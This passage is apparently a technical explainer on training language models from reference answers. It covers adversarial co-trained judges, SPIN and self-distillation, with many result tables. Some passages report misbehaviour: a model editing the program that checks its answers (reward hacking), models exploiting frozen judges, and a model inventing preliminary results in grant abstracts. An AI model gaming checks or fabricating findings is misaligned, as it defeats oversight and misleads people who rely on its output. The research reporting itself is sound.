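A reference-guided judge needs written instructions for using the reference, and its accuracy depends on their wording. A developer can instead train a judge to tell reference answers from the model's own. The model earns a reward when the judge mistakes its answer for a reference. Both keep training, so once the judge learns to recognise a habit that distinguishes the model's answers from references, answers with that habit stop earning rewards.

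This co-trained judge combines two older ideas. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers a reward from expert behaviour. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, train a generator against a classifier that separates its output from real data. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon joined the two in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a program to act like an expert by fooling such a classifier. Gradients from the classifier can pass through the pixels of an image but not through a discrete choice of words, so recent methods for language models treat the judge's score as a reward and train with GRPO.

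### Why a co-trained judge can protect variety

Take the earlier example, where 40% of reference poems describe the journey, 30% the bedroom and 30% the farewell. Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of references and model-written poems. If an approach has a share $\rho$ among the references and $\pi$ among the model's poems, the ideal judge gives a poem with that approach this probability of being a reference:

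$$D^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) uses this probability directly as a reward. If the model always writes about the journey, a journey poem scores 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, while a bedroom poem would score 0.3/0.3, or 1. A reward for matching the reference would still be highest for a journey poem.

| Model's probabilities for journey, bedroom, farewell | Score for journey | Score for bedroom or farewell | Average reward |
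|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average reward is highest when the model uses each approach exactly as often as the references do. At that point every approach gets the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them.

Training can fall short of this in two ways. First, GRPO can reward only the poems the model writes. If 5% of its poems describe the bedroom, a group of eight rollouts includes at least one such poem about 34% of the time. If none of its poems do, no rollout ever earns the higher score.

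Second, the model can overshoot. If it switches entirely to the bedroom, the ideal scores become 0.23 for the bedroom and 1 for the journey, and it may switch back. Mixing old answers into the judge's training reduces this risk. If half of the model's poems in the judge's training data are old journey poems and half are new bedroom poems, the journey scores 0.44, the bedroom 0.38 and the farewell 1. Switching back to the journey then gains little, and the largest reward goes to the farewell, which the model has not used.

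### Comparing a reference with the model's answer

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from the same goal as SFT, which is to make the references probable. For a model that reasons before it answers, the exact probability is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which is far too long to compute. They instead look for a reward $r_\phi$ such that a model trained on it would make the references probable. With $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty, the parameters $\phi$ move in the direction

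$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{references}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

Each update raises the reward for references and lowers it for the model's current answers. Training a judge to tell the two apart has the same effect.

In a method called RARO, the judge sees a reference and a model's answer to the same prompt. It reasons about them, then either picks the one it thinks is the reference or declares a tie. On mathematics, the judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the reference. The model gets 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Ties therefore give the model a steady reward when its answers are about as good as the references, rather than one that depends on the judge's guess.

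A single set of weights serves as both model and judge. Half of the judge's training pairs come from a replay buffer, a store of the model's past answers with their references.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the reference solutions. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 math problems. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each one.

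| Training | Countdown accuracy (1.5B model) | DeepMath accuracy (7B) | Wins against original poems (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, with the reference as the better answer | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward based on the reference's probability | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

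Without using a program to check answers, RARO comes close to RLVR on Countdown and achieves about 60% of RLVR's gain on DeepMath. The judge is trained only to identify the reference, but on these tasks the most useful clue for doing so is whether an answer is correct.

GPT-5 was the only judge of the poems. It preferred RARO's poems to the originals in 64 of 256 comparisons, against 15 for SFT. Human readers might see a smaller difference between RARO and SFT, or none. Cai and colleagues also didn't measure how varied the poems were.

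Another experiment suggests that the judge learned less about poetry than about mathematics. The researchers had the trained judge pick the best of several answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Its win rate on poetry stayed at 25.0%, but the 3B model's rose from 17.2% to 21.9%.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

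| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for writing and judging | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Judge gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The margin of error is about two points, so the benefit of sharing weights is uncertain. The replay buffer matters more. Without it, the model cycled through tricks that the judge had forgotten, until the judge rated nearly everything a tie. A judge that didn't reason also ended up rating every comparison a tie.

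### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to general chat in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD) and use GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts as references. They train a judge to score answers, using the same loss as an RLHF reward model. The reference always counts as the better answer and the model's latest answer as the worse one, so no person has to compare them.

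GPT-4o scored the models' answers, with 50 meaning as good as GPT-4o's own. On prompts like those in training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. In nearly every comparison with SFT or the untrained model, human evaluators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

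Length may explain some of the gain. The GAD model's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 319 after SFT and 329 for GPT-5-Chat. An ideal judge would have learned that unusually long answers came from the model.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) reran GAD on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and used three other models to score the answers. GAD beat SFT with all three scorers, but by only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

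The evidence on variety is less favourable. Ye and colleagues built a toy problem with ten possible outputs, in which the references formed several clusters but the model could represent only one. SFT spread the model's output across all the clusters, while GAD concentrated it on those the model could reach. They see this as an advantage, because the model sticks to answers it can produce well.

Training against the judge could narrow the range of poems the model writes. The ideal-judge calculation assumes that the model's bedroom poems are as good as the reference ones. If they are clumsy, the judge can tell that the model wrote them, and the model may get more reward for the journey poems it writes well.

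### Combining the judge with another reward

Damani and colleagues keep a separate test of quality and multiply the two rewards:

$$r(x, y) = v(x, y) \cdot D(x, y)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the answer passes the test and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the judge's probability that the answer is a reference. Their method, VARL, therefore gives no reward to an answer that resembles a reference but fails the test.

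For stories, the test was whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred the model's story to a human one from Reddit. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which played no part in training. A model trained on the test alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, a fault that was almost absent from stories by people or by models trained with the other methods.

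VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix on 15 features such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue. A stronger KL penalty preserved less of that mix and reduced the win rate. Damani and colleagues think this is because the penalty applies to each token, while the judge assesses the whole story.

The judge in these experiments read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Methods that give the judge the whole answer may have the same problem.

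With the judge's reward alone, the model's stories stayed close to the human mix, but the win rate barely improved. Similarly, when the model had to repair faulty programs, the judge alone taught it to make small edits as human programmers do, but it fixed no more bugs. Adding the tests raised its success rate from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. The researchers suggest that the style of a fix is easy to see in an example, while its correctness is only implied.

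The judge can also expose cheating. In a version of Countdown where the model can edit the program that checks its answer, the model did so more than 96% of the time after training with RLVR, but only about 1% of the time with VARL. Because 10% of the references also cheated, an ideal judge would have pushed the model towards cheating at that rate, so the real judge evidently doesn't follow the ideal formula closely.

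### Whether a judge can learn what is correct

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) had more success with the judge as the only reward in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. In their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), a separate judge receives a prompt and one final answer, without the model's reasoning, and outputs "A" for a reference or "B" for a model's answer. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to "A".

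Suppose the question is "What is 17 times 24?" The reference is "408", and a model's wrong answer might be "418". Both are plain numbers, so the judge can't tell them apart by style and has to learn something about multiplication.

The researchers tested this on three tasks where a program could check the answers, but used the program only to measure results. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, the version of Countdown with an editable test, and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation that writes ethanol (C2H6O) as "CCO". The table shows accuracy, except for Countdown, where it shows the average reward from the checking program.

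| Training | Multiplication | Countdown | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RLVR | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge's reward multiplied by the program's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, smallest judge tested | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

RAL's small leads over RLVR in multiplication and Countdown are within the margin of error, but RAL is clearly ahead on formulas. One likely reason is that RLVR learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all wrong, whereas the judge can still score a nearly correct formula above one that is far off.

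SFT scores much higher on formulas, at 0.945 against 0.816. Bou and colleagues suggest that this task needs little explicit reasoning. Multiplying four-digit numbers does need it, and the model learned almost nothing from SFT on the products alone. Developers should therefore try SFT before training a judge, at least where a model can produce the answer directly.

The larger judges had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks, while the smallest were the same size as the model being trained. On Countdown, smaller judges stopped helping or made the model worse as training continued, while training with the 32-billion-parameter judge had overtaken RLVR by step 4,000. RAL also trained for longer than RLVR, so the two methods didn't use equal compute. VARL's experiments lasted only one pass through the data, or roughly 120 updates on Countdown, and used a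 judge no larger than the model. Those differences may explain why training with VARL's judge didn't teach the model to answer correctly.

In GAD, by contrast, the model's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when Ye and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. A stronger judge may recognize a chat model's answers too easily by their style and give them all similarly low scores. Answers that are numbers or formulas have fewer stylistic clues, and RAL also pauses the judge's training when the judge becomes too accurate.

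The title of Bou and colleagues' paper slightly overstates how little the judge receives. In Countdown, the judge's prompt includes the criteria for a valid solution and whether the answer changed the test file. The researchers also used a program to discard invalid reference solutions. A developer with only unchecked answers would have neither advantage.

### What happens when the judge stops learning

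Bou and colleagues also asked a model to write a plausible research abstract, without telling it which subject to write about. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical, so the model could learn the subject only through the judge.

For comparison, the model was also trained against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's prompt named the field and asked it to pick the real abstract from a pair in which the other was generated. The model's reward rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is outside biomedicine. The wording and invented measurements varied, but the study was essentially the same each time.

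With a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety in meaning fell, then returned to about its starting level. The ideal-judge calculation predicts this kind of recovery. Once 98% of the model's abstracts are about oysters and almost none of the references are, an oyster abstract scores close to zero.

But Haiku also lacked the co-trained judge's training on the references, and it gave only rewards of 0 or 1. In a fairer test, Ye and colleagues trained a judge on the references and the model's answers, froze it, and then trained the model against it. After about 300 steps, the model was exploiting the judge with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With a judge that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

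The abstract task also favours variety more than most tasks do, because every rollout responds to the same prompt, so the judge can learn how often each subject appears among 5,000 references. If each prompt has only one reference, the judge has to learn which patterns the model overuses across many prompts.

### Passing as a reference is not the same as being good

For their hardest test, Bou and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the titles of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had it write the abstracts. The judge was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. People who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract and a generated one for the same title, and tried to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they were wrong.

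| Writer | Human evaluators fooled |
|---|---|
| RAL | 55% |
| Same model before training | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

The experts did no better than guessing at telling RAL's abstracts from the real ones. The margin of error is about nine points, so the gain over the untrained model could partly be chance. Five leading language models did better than the experts, choosing wrongly in 35% of comparisons with RAL and at most 4% with any other version or model, including one trained with SFT on the real abstracts.

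These figures measure only whether an abstract looks real. Nobody asked the evaluators which proposal was better or which they would fund. Before any training, the 32-billion-parameter model's abstracts fooled people more often than those of three much stronger models. Its proposals were probably not better, and the stronger models may have a more recognisable style.

The content of the abstracts is a more serious problem. Bou and colleagues report that the model began to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings as training progressed. One abstract states that the applicants' nanomedicine protected mice from kidney injury better than the most advanced drug in development. Another states that the applicants had identified a gene, Zfp335, that young blood stem cells need. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the experts.

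The model had only a title, so it either invented these results or recalled them from other people's work. In a real application, presenting them as the applicants' own would be misconduct. The training encourages the model to include such results, because real abstracts often report preliminary findings and the judge can't tell whether an experiment took place. An abstract that left them out would be easier to identify as generated. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the model and the judge, so the judge could penalise claims that don't match them.

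The method also discourages answers that are better than the references. Suppose 1% of reference poems end with a surprising image, and the model learns to do this in 20% of its poems. An ideal judge would score those poems 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. A separate quality test doesn't remove this penalty in VARL, because the result is still multiplied by the judge's low score.

Passing as a reference is therefore a good goal when the references are better than anything the model can write and the judge can detect what makes them good. Multiplication meets both conditions. Published poems are better than anything a small model can write, but the tournament results give reason to doubt that the judge can detect what makes them good. Grant abstracts fail the second condition when their value depends on facts the judge can't see.

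### Instability and cost

Two models that train against each other can easily fall into cycles. In RARO's poetry training, the model's rewards, the judge's rewards and the quality scores all oscillated, although the quality scores rose overall. In the NIH experiment, the judge's accuracy repeatedly fell when the model found a new way to fool it, then recovered as the judge learned to detect it. The share of language models fooled also fluctuated, so the result depends partly on when the developer stops training.

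RARO, VARL and the NIH experiment all train the judge on some of the model's old answers. Ma and colleagues tested this change by itself. When old answers made up half of the judge's training pairs, scores were 1 to 2 points higher than with ordinary GAD, and the judge's accuracy fell below chance once over 748 updates instead of six times.

Developers also try to keep the model and the judge evenly matched. VARL and RAL pause the judge's training when its accuracy passes a threshold, usually 75% or 80%. GAD first trains the model with SFT while the judge learns to score. Without this initial judge training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.0, no better than the 49.2 from SFT alone.

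Turning the judge's scores into updates can also cause problems, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls this the key remaining challenge for GAD. As with overlap scores, GRPO can scale up tiny differences that are only noise. RARO and VARL avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

The extra compute needed for training depends mostly on the size of the judge. Because RARO uses one set of weights for both the model and the judge, each step took only 15% to 32% longer than with RLVR, though it needed more steps on Countdown. Training the 14-billion-parameter model with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The NIH experiment needed a judge seven times the size of the model, and each update trained that judge on 3,072 examples. Developers can discard the judge after training, so running the finished model takes no extra compute.

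## Self-improvement that starts from reference answers

A co-trained judge also needs training, and sometimes has to be larger than the model it trains. In self-improvement, the model instead supplies its own training signal, for example by comparing its own answers. A developer with reference answers can add outside information by showing the model a reference while it judges its answers.

### What a model can learn from itself

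Training a model on its own output often helps, even though it can't add information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it helps because models tend to be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. They define a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ as any score for an answer that comes from the starting model alone, and use "sharpening" to mean training that shifts the model towards answers with a high self-reward.

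The simplest self-reward is the log-probability the starting model assigns to the whole answer. It's easy to compute for one answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be impractically slow. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers per prompt and kept the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step. For some model-task pairs, they also ran SFT on the selected answers, and the trained model kept a significant part of the improvement.

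Sharpening works only if a high self-reward goes with high quality. On competition mathematics, correct answers did tend to be more probable than wrong ones. On a poem, the most probable answer may just be the most conventional. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model under this self-reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, 40% of the poems were about the journey, 30% about the bedroom and 30% about the farewell. If each approach counts as a single answer, the journey's share rises to 92% at a $\beta$ of 0.1, compared with 64% for the reward that matches a reference.

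Sharpening also needs coverage, meaning the starting model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues prove that selecting from the model's samples can't work efficiently without coverage, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement.

The argument applies only partly to training with references. SFT on references adds outside information. A judge that reads the reference can recognise a good answer that the model alone would have misjudged, but it still has to choose among answers the model wrote. If all five candidates are dull, the reference can only help the judge find the least dull one. The judge's choice also conveys at most 4.3 bits per prompt, about as much as four yes-or-no answers, because there are only 20 ways to pick a best and a worst answer out of five.

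### Judging its own answers with a reference

Shi and colleagues used their reference-guided judge for self-improvement. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they first trained themselves with SFT on the Tülu 3 data. The training had two stages:

1. **SFT on the references.** Each model trained for two passes on DeepSeek-V3's answers to the 60,000 prompts.
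2. **DPO on its own answers.** The model from the first stage wrote five answers to each prompt. The same model then compared all ten possible pairs with the RefEval prompt and the reference in view. The answers with the best and worst average results became the pair for DPO.

The second stage took 600,000 comparisons. The model made them all before DPO began, so the judge didn't improve along with the model.

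The table shows win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH). ArmoRM is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The models in the last five rows all start from the SFT model and differ only in how the researchers chose the best and worst answers.

| Training | Llama, AE | Llama, AH | Qwen, AE | Qwen, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no SFT on references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
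| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Self-judging with the reference does about as well as ArmoRM on Llama and slightly better on Qwen, and it uses no preference data. The differences between rows show how much each step contributed.

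| Step | Llama, AE | Llama, AH | Qwen, AE | Qwen, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 28.9 | 15.1 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
| Self-judging without a reference | 13.6 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| Showing the judge the reference | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Most of the benefit of the references comes from copying them. Showing them to the judge accounts for between 5% and 16% of the total improvement. The 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard could be chance, because the margins of error for the two self-judging methods overlap. These percentages may understate how much references help a judge, because the judge without a reference had already trained on all 60,000 of them.

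The overlap scores improved on SFT in every column, but by less than self-judging did. BERTScore came within a point of reference-free self-judging on Llama's Arena-Hard score but fell far behind on AlpacaEval.

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model.

| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references, AE | DeepSeek-V3 references, AH | GPT-4o-mini references, AE | GPT-4o-mini references, AH |
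|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-judging, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

They conclude that a reference helps the judge whichever model wrote it. The size of the effect is much less clear. Showing the judge the weaker references added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The second gain is large mainly because self-judging without a reference barely improved on SFT in that run, whereas it had added 11.6 points in the run that used DeepSeek-V3's references. The large gain is at least as likely to reflect a weak run as a real benefit from weaker references.

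The choice of reference writer mattered more than the choice of judge on AlpacaEval. The final scores there are 73.1 and 44.4, though part of that difference may again be due to style.

### Preferring the reference to its own answer

An earlier method, SPIN, needs no judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They started from a model that had already been through SFT and had it answer the SFT prompts. SPIN then trains the model to prefer each reference answer to its own. The new model writes the next set of answers, and the process repeats.

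The loss is the DPO loss, with the reference as the better answer, the model's own answer as the worse one, and the copy from the previous round as the starting model. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model is trained to distinguish references from the old model's answers, as a co-trained judge is. They prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the references. In the poem example, the model would end up with the references' 40/30/30 mix.

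In one training pair, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference says it has no current data but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The model's answer is that 55% go by car. SPIN pushes the model away from its own answer without checking either claim.

They tested SPIN on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from its original SFT data. SPIN raised the model's average on a leaderboard of mostly factual and reasoning tests from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. More SFT on the same data either did not help or made the model worse. SPIN's results were comparable to those of DPO with 62,000 additional preference pairs.

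These results date from early 2024. SPIN, like rewards for resembling a reference, makes a model worse once it writes better than its references. It may also fail well before that point. In the RARO experiments, DPO with the reference as the preferred answer did no better than SFT on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics or poetry.

### Teaching itself token by token

DPO compares whole answers, so it doesn't show which words made one better. On-policy self-distillation, which two research teams introduced in early 2026, gives the model feedback on every token. The same model is both student and teacher. The student receives only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher receives the prompt, the reference and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

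With $q_t$ for the teacher's probabilities at token $t$ and $p_t$ for the student's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, p_t\big)\Big], \qquad q_t = \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t}), \quad p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is a copy of the model that this update doesn't change.

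Suppose the student has written "17 times 20 is 340, and 17 times 4 is" and gives "68" a probability of 70%. The teacher has the reference answer, 408, so it might give "68" a probability of 95%. Training then raises the student's probability for "68" in working that the student generated. SFT would instead have trained the student to reproduce the reference's working.

The clearest results are in mathematics. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on three sets of competition problems.

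| What the teacher received | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a suitable method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| A general way to frame the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Type of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The gains over no training are somewhat inflated, because each trained score combines the best result from eight checkpoints on each test. The full solution has little advantage over much shorter hints. On the two larger models, a hint of about 20 to 40 tokens did at least as well as the full solution, which averaged 657 tokens, and the final answer alone scored within 0.2 points of the full solution. The smallest model did best with the full solution, but it did almost as well when its teacher was told only the type of problem.

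### Does the teacher need the right reference?

If a one-line description of the problem works as well as its solution, the student may be learning something other than the solution. Several studies from August to November 2026 tested this by removing the teacher's reference or replacing it with an irrelevant or wrong one.

Most of them used Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason at length in a thinking mode. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) kept the student in direct mode and varied the teacher. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics tests, which was 35.6 before training.

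| What the teacher received | Teacher answers directly | Teacher in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Solution to another problem | 67.6 | not reported |
| No reference | nothing to learn at first | 60.3 |

A direct-mode teacher without a reference starts out identical to the student, so it provides no training signal. In every other case the model improved greatly, and it improved most when the solution was for a different problem. In a separate run on science questions, the correct reference raised the average only from 52.8 to 53.3.

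Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured the reference's contribution more carefully. They prepared 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six versions of the reference that ended in the same answer. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when its thinking teacher had no reference, 1.7 when the teacher had another problem's answer, and 3.1 when the teacher had a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing six versions.

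The Qwen model improved most on problems that, before training, it never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. The training seems to have made an existing ability easier to use, which fits the idea of sharpening. The reference had a clearer effect on a second model, SmolLM3-3B. Halfway through training, using a complete record of the reasoning as the reference added 2.0 points over using no reference. By the end, SmolLM3 was worse than before training, with or without the reference.

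### The teacher as a switch for thinking

He, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, calling the teacher a "thinking switch". A teacher that has read the solution has little need to reconsider its steps, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait". A student that matches it should therefore think less. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with the loss above, its answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 14.8% to 9.4%.

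The version of the method that improves scores adds a cap on how much each possible token can contribute to the loss, set at 0.0000001 in these experiments. The cap is meant to keep training stable, but He and colleagues show that it can reverse the direction of the update.

Suppose the next word is either "so" or "wait". The student gives each 50%, while the teacher gives "so" 70% and "wait" 30%. Without the cap, training moves the student towards 30% for "wait". With the cap, the term for "so" exceeds the limit and no longer affects the update.

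$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

so the student moves away from the teacher and hesitates more. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6% with the cap, while its answers more than doubled in length.

To test the idea, they trained models to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 73.8% accuracy, and 71.5% when the teacher's solutions came from unrelated problems. With further training, answers could grow until they hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero because the model never finished.

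The same effect may explain why an unrelated solution helped in Shrestha and Tessier's experiments. They used the same tiny cap with their direct-mode teacher, so the solution could have helped by changing how long the student thought. But He and colleagues measured accuracy on only 30 problems and kept the models' built-in thinking mode off throughout. Their results show that this form of training can lengthen reasoning without useful references, but not that a student can never learn from a reference.

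### Wrong solutions and different solutions

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found that wrong references can still contain useful content. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on solutions from a larger Qwen model, some with the right final answer and some with a wrong one. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in points.

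| Training | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct solutions | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| SFT on incorrect solutions | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| Self-distillation, correct solutions | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation, incorrect solutions | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Self-distillation, model's own correct solutions | +0.83 | +1.02 |

On problems with images, the larger model's solutions helped about three times as much as the student's own. Most of the improvement came on problems that the larger model could solve and the student couldn't. On those problems, accuracy rose by 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with incorrect ones. A change in thinking style alone doesn't easily explain this.

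The wrong solutions did little harm because most of their steps were still useful. A correct and an incorrect solution changed the teacher's probabilities in nearly the same direction, except near the end of the student's answer. The final answer accounted for at most 2.3% of the tokens, and 69% of the students' training responses hit the length limit before giving a final answer. The incorrect solutions were also probably close to correct, since the larger model had solved each of these problems on another attempt. A developer could perhaps skip checking such references, but the finding doesn't extend to a reference that is wrong throughout.

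Two correct references can also lead the teacher to different predictions. In one example from *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026), one valid solution was swapped for another, and the teacher's two lists of the five most likely next tokens had only one token in common. Saadi and Wang hide random parts of the reference several times and average the teacher's predictions. This made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of 500 problems and improved accuracy on mathematics and science tests.

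The problem should be worse for poems, where references differ in subject as well as method, but averaging across prompts may protect variety at the start of a poem. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to the approach its reference takes and 5% to each of the others. With the usual 40/30/30 split, the target that minimises the average loss is then 39% for the journey and 30.5% for each of the others, close to the references' own mix. The mismatch causes trouble later, when the student is halfway through a bedroom poem and the teacher's reference is about a train.

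### Tests on open-ended questions

The studies above cover mathematics and some science, where a reference leads to one right answer. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) tested self-distillation on open-ended questions. It gave the teacher either a reference answer or a rubric, and compared this with SFT and with GRPO using rubric-based rewards. The first three columns show scores on HealthBench, and the last shows scores on ResearchQA, a set of research questions also graded with rubrics. The self-distillation rows give the best of four training set-ups.

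| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.269 | 0.141 | 0.574 |
| SFT on references | 0.136 | 0.251 | 0.189 | not reported |
| GRPO with rubric reward | 0.193 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.576 |
| Self-distillation, reference | 0.172 | 0.274 | 0.134 | 0.642 |
| Self-distillation, rubric | 0.215 | 0.347 | 0.213 | 0.666 |

On HealthBench, showing the teacher a reference made almost no difference. On ResearchQA it helped a lot, though a rubric was still better.

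Bablani and colleagues also investigated why the reference had so little effect on HealthBench by comparing the teacher's next-token probabilities with and without it. The KL divergence between the two was 1.67 per token when the text so far came from the reference itself, but only 0.19 when it came from the student's own answer. For a rubric, the divergence was about 0.3 in both cases. The reference is very informative about how to continue its own text but much less so about how to continue a different answer, and the same would apply to the student's bedroom poem.

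Grading with rubrics again favours models trained with rubrics. The ResearchQA experiment also had unusually suitable references, each the best of six answers from GPT-5.1. Its gain of 6.8 points shows that self-distillation from references can work on long answers, at least when the references are good and the questions are factual. Bablani and colleagues leave creative writing to future work.

### Building a substitute reference

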